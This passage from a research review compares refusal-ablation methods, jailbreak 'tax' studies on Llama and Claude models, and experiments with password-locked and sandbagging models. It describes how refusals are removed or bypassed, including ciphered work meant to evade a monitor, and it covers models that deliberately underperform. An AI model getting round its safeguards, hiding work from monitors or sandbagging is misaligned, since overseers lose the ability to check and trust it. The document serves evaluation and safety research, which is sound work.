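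| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

The choice of method often mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen3.8-27B still refused 74.3% of the prompts after plain ablation but only 14.0% after projected ablation. Gemma-4-31B refused 0.6% after ARA and 90.1% after plain ablation, which failed, since the original model refused 89.3%. In the plain ablation search, every setting that brought refusals on the practice prompts below 98% changed the model by at least thirty times the limit. Something similar has happened with Gemma 3, and other researchers attributed it to a few unusually large activation values that dominate the averages. Young did not test whether this explains the failure on Gemma 4.

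An evaluator who tried all four methods on each model and kept the best would have had at most 18% of the prompts refused by nine of the ten models, and 26.6% by Gemma-2-27B. Projected ablation was best for five models, ARA for four and four-direction ablation for one. On one data-centre GPU, a search on the larger models took a median of 18 minutes with the direction-based methods and 81 minutes with ARA, so trying several methods takes little compute.

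Young switched reasoning off for every model, including the two newer Qwen models, whose standard chat format starts with reasoning. These figures may therefore be too optimistic for models that reason before answering, as Halloran's results for Qwen3 4B Thinking suggest.

### Why the pairs gave different answers

Young predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusals than the older one under every method. None of the four main pairs matched this prediction. The next table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

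| Pair | Unedited | Average of the direction-based methods | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo results fit Weidmann's account best. Before editing, the two OLMo models refused about equally often, but the direction-based methods worked far worse on the newer one, while ARA worked about as well on both. The newer Mistral Small model refused more than the older one before ablation, but ablation reduced both models' refusal rates to about the same level.

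The increase for Gemma depends on the prompts, so an evaluator who used a different set could have reached the opposite conclusion. The direction-based methods left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one on the malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points less on the public test sets. Excluding the failed edit also changes the overall result from a 4.7-point increase to a 1.1-point decrease.

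In the larger Qwen pair, ARA did much worse on the newer model, but chance may explain part of the difference. Someone else had already published an ARA version of Qwen3.8-27B made with the same default settings, and it refused 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's version.

Heretic's search starts from random settings, so two runs can end with quite different models. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair to measure this variation. The refusal rate changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference for ARA disappeared. He estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single run. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 9.2, or about 13 points, so a gap between two models must exceed about 26 points to stand out clearly from chance. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the main pairs show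 a gap that large.

Even that number is uncertain. Young ran each search on the larger models only once, so had to use the estimate of chance variation from the small ones. If runs vary less when the refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%, which seems likely, only the rise from 3.6% to 65.0% after projected ablation in OLMo still stands out among the five comparisons.

One possible cause of that rise is that OLMo and Gemma models rescale each block's output, which restores part of a deleted direction. Young adjusted projected ablation for this rescaling in the four affected models. Refusals fell in all four, but by only 7.5 points in Olmo-3.1-32B, so rescaling can't be the main cause there. Another possible cause is more varied wording in the refusals used for training. Young's review cites Labunets (2026), in which such variety made ablation less effective in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.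 Nobody has tested that explanation on the 32-billion-parameter models.

### What removal cost

Young tested every model's capabilities with MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, IFEval, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Across the 42 edited models, the change in average score ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Most losses were small, as in the Safety Gap experiments.

The adjusted version of projected ablation did much more damage. On Gemma-4-31B it lowered refusals from 40.4% to about 20.5%, but the average score fell by 21.4 points. HumanEval fell by 53.0 points, MBPP by 33.6, IFEval by 10.4 and MMLU-Pro by 9.7. Since the average covers all five tests, GSM8K must have changed by less than a point. An evaluator who checked only school mathematics would have missed the damage, and might then have mistaken the model's lost programming ability for evidence that it was harmless in cyberattacks.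 On OLMo-2-32B the adjusted edit lowered refusals by 3.1 points and the average score by 8.1, again mostly because of programming.

Removing more refusals doesn't have to reduce capability more. ARA left Gemma-4-31B with almost no refusals, and the model's average capability fell by no more than 4.2 points, the largest drop for any of the 42 models. Young also tested eight ablated models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than his best version of the same model. For example, the refusal rates were 1.4% against his 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.7% against his 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B. Their average capability stayed within one point of the original's. His table therefore shows the results of a limited search, not the lowest refusal rates these models can reach.

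Ablation can also damage a model's capabilities without making it much more compliant. Winninger ran MMLU on Qwen 3 models after removing up to five directions from them. The 8-billion-parameter model kept its score, but the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower, for reasons he could not explain, even though it still resisted most harmful requests.

Fafuła found that models made more optimistic decisions after ablation, a change that wouldn't appear on any of these tests. His draft paper, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), describes an experiment in which original and ablated models bet on whether prices would rise or fall. The ablated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words that express uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. Yet Gemma reported less confidence after ablation and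 Qwen reported more, so the side effects are hard to predict from one model to the next. According to Fafuła's analysis, worse instruction-following does not explain the results. He attributes the ablated models' apparent betting success to the market's direction in the period tested, and found no real skill in any version.

### First-token KL divergence

The limit that Young put on each edit used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the original model gives each possible next token *i* the probability P(*i*) and the edited model gives it Q(*i*), the divergence is

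D = Σᵢ P(*i*) log(P(*i*)/Q(*i*)).

D is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the original model starts its answer with one word 80% of the time and with another 20% of the time, and the edit changes this to 60% and 40%. Then D = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.09, using natural logarithms. Heretic computes D for the first token of the answer to each of 100 harmless prompts and takes the average. Young's limit for this average was 0.1.

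This check is fast because the model produces only one token per prompt. It is also a reasonable way to catch an edit that has broken the model outright. But a correct program may need hundreds of tokens, and the first one is weak evidence about the rest. If an edit gives each token a 0.5% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 200-token program will be correct only 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37% of the time, even though the first token looks almost unchanged. Harmless everyday prompts also reveal little about how an edit affects programming.

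Across 56 edited models, Young found essentially no relationship between first-token divergence and the change in capability (rank correlation −0.03). The two largest capability losses, on Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-2-32B, came from edits that stayed within the limit.

A measure that covers whole answers tracked changes in capability better. Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less probable each token became after the edit. Arditi and colleagues had also used this measure, which is the increase in loss on the model's own answers. Its rank correlation with the change in capability was −0.48, so models that had changed more tended to lose more capability. The correlation is too weak for the measure to replace a capability test. The successful public releases had changed more than Young's best models, yet lost almost no capability.

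### Mathematics after ablation

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier comparison of tools, also shows that first-token divergence is a poor guide. Young tried four ablation tools on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He measured refusals for eight models after editing them with an older version of Heretic, and ran general tests on three of those before and after the edit.

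| Model | First-token divergence | Refusals, of 100 | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | 16 | 44.6% | 40.1% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.248 | 25 | 70.9% | 52.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | 16 | 48.5% | 48.4% |

Mistral had the largest divergence of the three, but its mathematics score did not fall. DeepSeek had the smallest divergence of all eight models, yet it lost 4.5 points in mathematics, more than sampling error would usually produce. Yi lost 18.8 points in mathematics, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.6.

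Young also ran the general tests after using two simpler tools, DECCP and ErisForge, which apply one edit without searching for the best settings. GSM8K scores fell by an average of 0.13 points with DECCP and 0.28 points with ErisForge, compared with 7.81 points with Heretic. Most of Heretic's loss comes from Yi, and without that model its average loss would be 2.3 points. DECCP raised Yi's score by 1.5 points, though a change of that size could be due to chance.

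Young concludes that the simpler tools preserve capability better, but he reports refusal counts only for Heretic. The comparison therefore can't show which tool makes the best helpful-only model, since a tool that did nothing would preserve capability perfectly.

The missing refusal counts also weaken Young's suggestion that refusal and mathematics may share some of the model's internal machinery. If they did, every edit that removed Yi's refusals should have hurt its mathematics. Two tools left its mathematics intact, but without those counts we can't tell whether they removed its refusals. Young also offers a simpler explanation, that an early mistake in a calculation spoils everything after it. In his later tests on Gemma-4-31B, programming ability collapsed but mathematical ability did not, which suggests that no single skill is always the first to suffer.

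The number of remaining refusals varied just as much. Heretic left 2 refusals per 100 prompts in Zephyr 7B and 54 in StableLM 2 12B. Zephyr's developers trained it without particular attention to safety, so it may have refused few prompts even before ablation. The models that still refused the most prompts also tended to have the largest divergence. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Models with safety built into pretraining

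Safety data in pretraining makes it hard to find an earlier checkpoint that never learned to refuse, and it may also make ablation less effective. An earlier project, Safety Pretraining, used ingredients much like those that Sam and colleagues tested on models with 1.7 billion parameters, and released a checkpoint for each of several combinations. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) ablated six of these checkpoints and four ordinary models. It tested each model before and after ablation on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with ChatGPT-5 as the main judge.

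The checkpoint trained on filtered text and on harmful pages rewritten as cautionary material refused harmful prompts most often before ablation, but answered many of them afterwards. Adding tags that mark harmful text made the refusals much more durable, and so did adding conversations in which an assistant declines. The checkpoint that combined all of these methods changed least. Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals, GLM-4 and SmolLM2 also lost some, and Qwen3 lost none.

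Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, and that combining several measures spreads the safety signal through the model. Their experiment supports combining measures, at least in these small models. It doesn't really test the claim about refusals alone, because none of the six checkpoints had refusal conversations as its only safety measure. Adding such conversations to the rewritten text did make the model harder to ablate.

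Their way of finding the direction also raises doubts about how resistant these models are. They describe subtracting each group's average from its activations, pooling the two groups, and taking the direction along which the pooled activations vary most. But subtracting the averages removes the difference between them, which is what Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction. If the description is accurate, the method finds the main way prompts differ within each group, which may have little to do with refusal, although it evidently did affect refusal in some models, because their refusals fell.

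Winninger removed most of the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with five directions, and Young's run of Heretic left the same model with 25 refusals per 100 prompts. This suggests that a model that keeps refusing after one simple edit may stop refusing after a better one, and the same could be true of the checkpoints with safety pretraining. Agnihotri and colleagues also measured only refusals, so their study can't show how much capability a model would lose after a stronger edit.

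### Counting the refusals that remain

The refusal rate measured after ablation depends on how a refusal is defined. Heretic guides its search by counting answers that contain any of 33 phrases typical of refusals, whereas a judge such as WildGuard evaluates the whole answer.

Keyword searches and judges that read the whole answer differ most on answers that come with a warning. An ablated model may explain that something is illegal and then describe how to do it. A keyword search counts this as a refusal, but a judge usually doesn't. In 2025, Young compared the two methods on 900 responses from six ablated models. The models answered 72.2% of the prompts according to the keyword search, and 95.7% according to a classifier trained to tell refusals from disclaimers. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 50.0% and 100.0%, so most of the 42 refusals per 100 prompts in his main results for that model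 may have been disclaimers.

Shortening the list of phrases doesn't solve the problem. When Young dropped general words such as "illegal", the share of prompts that keyword matching counted as answered rose to 96.8%, almost the same as the classifier's share. But the two figures were close because responses wrongly flagged as refusals offset the refusals that the shorter list missed. The shorter list caught only 28.2% of the responses that the classifier labeled as refusals, compared with 71.8% for the full list.

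In his 2026 study, Young expected the opposite error, that keyword matching would miss refusals in ablated models. He found neither error consistently. Over the first 100 tokens, the part of the answer that Heretic checks, keyword matching and WildGuard gave almost the same average refusal rate. For individual models, their rates differed by an average of 7 percentage points, with either method sometimes higher. Over the full answers, keyword matching found more refusals than WildGuard, 39.9% against 31.5%, because many disclaimers come late. For the public releases, the rates were 22.9% and 6.4%.

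Ablation reduces the agreement between the two measures, keywords and WildGuard. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.39 for the ablated ones. Unedited models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases, and after ablation more of their answers mix warnings with help.

WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed much more closely on the ablated models, with a kappa of 0.82. This is only partly reassuring, because two language models can make the same mistakes. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human judgements on edited models. The OLMo results need particular care, because the Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and OLMo and trained both on some of the same prompts. But the difference between the older and newer OLMo models after direction-based ablation was also large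 using Qwen3Guard, at 32.3 points compared with 36.9 using WildGuard.

The choice of judge model can matter even more than the choice between a judge model and a keyword search. Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label their 20 systems' answers to the same 10 prompts, and the two agreed on 195 of the 200 answers. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts had a correlation of 0.98 with the human counts, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a keyword search. The correlation for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was negative. These correlations compare totals for each system, so they may hide errors on single answers. When models judged their own family's answers, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly everything a refusal, including answers that ChatGPT-5 had labelled as compliant.

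With reasoning models, it is harder to tell from the start of an answer whether the model will refuse. Winninger found that Qwen 3 begins its thinking with "Okay" whether or not it is going to refuse, and that the refusal may only come after a thousand tokens. Other models agree to help in the first line and decline in the second. He also describes a small Llama model that neither refused nor helped. It supplied a program for robbing a bank, but the program only printed messages. His two judges agreed on 84% of answers, and he reported both scores because neither judge was clearly better.

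Young's data contain many answers of this uncertain kind. In his four main pairs, a separate classifier labelled as harmful only 75.1% of the ablated models' answers that WildGuard had not counted as refusals. The 512-token cap adds to the uncertainty, since it cut off about two thirds of the non-refusals from all 42 models. He recommends that people label about 100 answers per pair of models on which the automatic measures disagree, and 50 on which they agree, to find out which measure is right. He did not do this himself, so his refusal rates are estimates from a single classifier that can make mistakes.

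## Experiments that check the quality of the recovered answers

Even an accurate count of refusals doesn't measure the quality of the remaining answers. Only an expert can judge instructions for a dangerous procedure, and even an expert can't tell whether the removal method caused a mistake or the model never knew the correct answer. Several experiments avoid both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. The researchers make a model withhold answers it can give, remove that restriction, and compare the model's accuracy with the original's.

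### Willing but useless answers

Jailbreak papers often report success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a more modest claim, a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a little-spoken language. They got mostly vague or incoherent text. They then built the StrongREJECT grader, which Dombrowski and colleagues later used to measure compliance. It scores each answer as

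score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*)/2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help and then offers nothing gets zero, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. StrongREJECT scored answers 0.01 too high on average, whereas a keyword search for refusals scored them 0.48 too high.

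A low score can mean that the model refused or that the jailbreak made its answer worse. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model whose developer had trained it not to refuse. Dolphin complies without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks had to come from the quality of the answers. They also applied the same jailbreaks to 171 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse them. In both tests, the jailbreaks that made ordinary models comply most often tended to lower the quality of the answers.

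The Dolphin result relies on a language model's judgment of the answers, and an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. The MMLU questions have known answers, but GPT-4o would have answered them without a jailbreak, so that test measures how much an odd prompt lowers a model's accuracy. It doesn't show what happens when a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal.

### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

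In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) closed this gap by making models refuse harmless subjects. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, and some competition mathematics. They produced the refusals in three ways.

- They gave Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters a system prompt that forbade answers on the subject. The jailbreaks could not alter this prompt.
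- They fine-tuned the two smaller Llama models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples to refuse questions on the subject.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the refusals that Anthropic had already trained into the model. GPT-4o reworded mathematics problems so that they dealt with topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, but kept the numbers and the logic the same.

The reworded problems could be harder simply because they are strange, so Nikolić and colleagues made a second version about unicorns and magic potions and used Claude's accuracy on those problems as the baseline.

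The models refused 69.5% to 99.6% of the mathematics problems, depending on the model and the method. Their other abilities stayed intact. For example, a Llama model that had learned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% before. If a jailbroken model then did badly at mathematics, the refusal training was probably not the cause.

Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as

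tax = (B − J)/B,

where B is the original model's accuracy on all the questions and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. The original Llama 3.1 70B got 93.9% of the GSM8K problems right. Suppose a jailbreak makes the refusing version answer 800 of the 1,000 problems and 400 of those answers are correct. Then J = 400/800 = 50%, and the tax is (93.9 − 50)/93.9 = 47%. The 200 remaining refusals lower the jailbreak's success rate to 80% but don't affect the tax.

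### Large losses and small ones

The most damaging jailbreak had a second language model rewrite the question repeatedly until the first one answered. Under this jailbreak, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy on GSM8K (92% in the paper's abstract), falling from 93.9% of answers correct to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, it lost more than 80% of its accuracy under the same jailbreak, and more than 40% under both translation of the questions and a related rewriting method.

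Some of this loss may come from the question rather than the model, since a rewriter can drop a number or change what the problem asks. To prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriter in the related method to change only the context around the question. The loss still exceeded 40%, so either the rewriter did not follow the instruction or the new context itself was distracting.

Other methods caused little or no loss of accuracy. Adding an instruction to the system prompt that cancelled the ban restored the model's full accuracy, which confirms that the model still had the ability. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions also preserved most of the model's accuracy, but the model then answered fewer than 20% of the biology questions, so an evaluator who chose this method for its accuracy would have few answers to score.

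Fine-tuning had little effect on accuracy either, both in models that refused because of a system prompt and in models trained to refuse. In contrast, the models that Ko and colleagues and Halloran fine-tuned lost a lot of skill. The difference probably lies in the training data. Nikolić and colleagues trained the model on ordinary questions from the forbidden subject with proper answers, so they trained the same skill that they tested. Evaluators seldom have expert answers to dangerous questions, and training on such answers would risk teaching the model the subject.

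How often a jailbreak worked did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. For example, on the biology questions, fine-tuning and the rewriting jailbreak got answers about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Souly and colleagues had found that more successful jailbreaks tended to reduce a model's capabilities more. The two findings may not conflict, because Souly and colleagues compared 37 jailbreaks and a weak tendency is easy to miss among the eight compared here. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the jailbreaks that worked most often on biology also reduced accuracy the most.

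Larger models and easier problems did not reliably reduce the loss of accuracy. With most jailbreaks, the largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smallest, and the rewriting methods reduced accuracy more on school mathematics than on competition problems. The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals were genuine, was 26%.

A jailbroken model can write a fluent answer that is wrong. In one example, Claude had to work out how much more one worker earned than another after 20 shipments and several raises. It solved the harmless version of the problem and refused the version about drug trafficking. After a jailbreak, it wrote a full solution to the trafficking version but applied some raises to the wrong shipments, and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

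The tax has two weaknesses. First, it compares the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers with the original model's accuracy on all questions. If a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, J will be too high and the tax too low, which matters most for methods that rarely work. Scoring both models on only the answered questions would remove this bias. Second, a multiple-choice test limits how large the tax can get. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on the biology questions, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so even a model that had lost all its knowledge would have a tax of only (79.2 − 25)/79.2 = 68%. In mathematics, the tax can approach 100%. A smaller tax on biology is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks preserve knowledge better than reasoning.

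### Newer Claude models

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller losses in the most capable models tested. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Nineteen disguised the text with a cipher, and the others used techniques such as role-play, injected instructions and strings found by automated search. Most of the 28 came from outside testers who had been attacking Anthropic's real safeguards.

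The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests of biology and general science, all harmless enough to ask directly. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for an answer, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best result for each jailbreak. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. Their measure of loss is

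loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak)/(accuracy without it).

Unlike the tax, this score covers every question, so a refusal or an unreadable answer lowers it. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy without a jailbreak, then its average across the 28 jailbreaks. The last row averages the relative losses on the five tests.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
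|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP biology | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (lab procedures) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
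| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Average loss | 33.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The average loss shrinks steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, but it can still matter for an evaluation. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking scored 70.9%, about the same as Sonnet 4 without a jailbreak. An evaluator who had only the jailbroken score would have placed Opus 4.6 well below its real level.

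Much of the trend comes from the ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that the better a model decoded the question, the better it answered (correlation 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. With the other kinds of jailbreak, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and was mostly small after that. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also caused larger losses (rank correlation 0.69), but the losses did not clearly depend on how unusual the text was.

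Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need only recall. To measure how much reasoning a test needs, Zhu and colleagues took the models' best accuracy without a jailbreak and subtracted their accuracy when they had to answer immediately. The difference was 1 point for WMDP biology and 25 points for GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, the average loss from jailbreaks was 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

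CloningScenarios, a test of multi-step work with DNA, is the main exception to the good results for Opus 4.6. Maximum thinking raised the model's score without a jailbreak from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the relative loss from jailbreaking grew. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the larger loss, because these questions are long and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them. The scores also move in steps of about 3 points, which implies that the test has only about 33 questions. Zhu and colleagues call the link to reasoning suggestive, since the five tests also differ in length and subject.

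They also ran a preliminary test on an agent that used tools and delegated parts of its work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals could not affect the result. The agent scored 58.6% on 30 biology tasks without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered that score by an average of 40%. The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak built on a pattern of examples.

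That average may overstate the loss for someone running an evaluation. When left alone, the agent decoded a disguised instruction once and then worked in plain text. Zhu and colleagues told it to continue in cipher, which it only partly did, because an attacker would have to hide the work from a monitor. An evaluator with the developer's permission wouldn't need to. But the four jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers also each reduced the agent's performance by more than 10%, so ciphers can't account for the whole loss. Zhu and colleagues had adapted the jailbreaks from ones written for single questions, and better adaptations might reduce performance less.

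### Why the two studies can both be right

The 91% is the worst result for one jailbreak, whereas the 7.7% is an average over 28 jailbreaks on the strongest model. Results varied widely in both studies. Nikolić and colleagues tested some methods that hardly reduced answer quality, and Zhu and colleagues tested a few ciphers that remained difficult for every Claude model.

The two studies also used different kinds of jailbreak. In the earlier study, the method with the largest tax used a language model to rewrite the question, and none of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study does this. A cipher preserves the question exactly for any model that can decode it, and a role-play template usually leaves the wording unchanged. Rewriting can lose information that no model, however capable, could recover. This difference may explain why the tax fell with capability among the Claude models but not among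 the Llama models.

Zhu and colleagues also worked harder to get good answers, trying ten ways of asking and keeping the best. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of the cases, and using only one would have lowered the jailbroken accuracy by several points for most jailbreaks. Another difference is that their questions were multiple-choice, while the largest losses in the earlier study came from mathematics problems where the model had to produce the answer itself.

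The two studies show that a jailbreak doesn't inevitably cause a large loss of skill, at least on short questions, but neither shows that a capable model will keep its skill on a dangerous task. Zhu and colleagues used questions that the models would have answered anyway, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and counted a jailbreak's result without requiring it to overcome a refusal. They also tested only one developer's models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An evaluator can measure how much skill a model loses under a particular jailbreak by applying the jailbreak to harmless questions of similar length and difficulty.

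### Abilities behind a password

Jailbreak studies start with a model that refuses openly, but other experiments use models that seem to try while giving worse answers than they could, which is called sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and used it only to check how far the recovered answers fell short.

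A convenient way to express the result is

share of the gap recovered = (A − L)/(U − L),

where L is the locked model's accuracy, U its accuracy with the password, and A its accuracy after the recovery attempt. If a locked model scores 20%, the password raises this to 70%, and fine-tuning raises it to 65%, then fine-tuning has recovered (65 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 90% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on good example answers recovered the hidden performance very well. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter example teaches so little. Examples from one part of mathematics also unlocked the rest, and when a model was locked on both programming and mathematics,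 examples from one helped with the other.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the fine-tuned model did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of its own performance with the password. Adding more examples of the same quality did not close the gap. Training on examples from a subject that was not locked also recovered little of the locked performance. Both results suggest that dangerous skills would be hard to recover with mediocre answers or with training on unrelated tasks.

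Reinforcement learning can replace the examples if someone can tell good answers from bad ones. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code criticism. It did poorly in mathematics when the model had learned to imitate a teacher that almost never solved a problem. A locked model that gets 10% of its answers right produces about 64 good ones in 640 attempts, while one that gets 0.1% right produces fewer than one on average. An evaluator who rewards correct answers to hard questions could also find too few to train on.

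Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locks may be unusually easy to remove because they first trained the model to do each task well. In a toy task with very small models, a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to remove as one added afterwards. They also consider their models a poor test of jailbreaks and other prompts, because they did not try to make the locks resist prompting.

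*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training easily recover hidden answers from password-locked models. A method's success on such a model may therefore show only that the lock was weak.

### Harder locks

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested stronger locks. One team modified a set of models. A second team, which did not know how the first had trained them, tried to find out which ones were underperforming. Two of the modified models, Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating the output probabilities of a weaker model, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises.

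Prompting was unreliable. The second team showed the models solved examples and tried sixteen system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant. Cedar improved less than some unlocked models. Several irrelevant prompts also helped unlocked models, so an improvement did not show that a model had hidden abilities.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task removed the lock from both models. The team took the demonstration from a stronger Claude model, trained the locked model on it many times, and kept the highest-scoring version. For Cedar, this always produced a higher score than the password. For Oak, the password raised the score on the hacking exercises by 13 points and the demonstration by about 35. By the formula above, training recovered 35/13, or about 270%, of the gap, so most of the improvement can't have come from removing the lock. The demonstration may have shown Oak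 how to approach the exercises, or choosing the best-scoring version may have inflated the result.

Demonstrations also improved unlocked models, in one case by 10 points on GPQA Diamond. In noughts and crosses, an extreme example, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. Demonstrations are therefore good at preventing underestimates of a model's ability, but they can also add to that ability.

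The demonstration also had to match the task. Training Cedar on a GPQA question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak was locked only on those exercises, and training it on other tasks had no effect on the lock.

Editing a model's activations can also unlock some password-locked models without changing their weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) sets part of a model's activations to the value associated with honest answers. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning. It was less reliable for programming, where one general-purpose model recovered little and wrote less fluently. It is unknown whether the edit would work on a model that had learned to underperform without being deliberately locked.

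### Does a lock resemble a refusal?

Developers can add both locks and refusals through fine-tuning. A small amount of further training can often remove either one, and editing a few directions in the activations sometimes works too. But the edit that opened the trained locks had to move the activations to a particular value far from zero. Refusal ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, so it might not open a lock.

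The most direct comparison comes from Taylor and colleagues, who applied ordinary anti-refusal fine-tuning to the models in their game. Refusals fell almost to zero, but none of the models got better at the tasks, and scores on most tasks dropped. Other training settings made no real difference. The lock and the refusals were separate obstacles, at least in these models.

Earlier studies had found that anti-refusal training did recover locked abilities. Taylor and colleagues suspect that those studies used training data much closer to the tests, which would fit their results with Oak. If so, the training worked because it included tasks similar to the locked one, and removing refusals contributed little.

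The model that Nikolić and colleagues taught to refuse mathematics is closer to an ordinary refusing model than Cedar is, because it declined in words and the researchers could see which questions it had declined. But it learned to refuse one clearly marked subject from a single dataset, whereas a deployed model's refusals come from several stages of training and depend on what the user seems to want. Claude's refusals of the reworded mathematics problems don't have this limitation, because they came from the training Anthropic gave Claude for real use.

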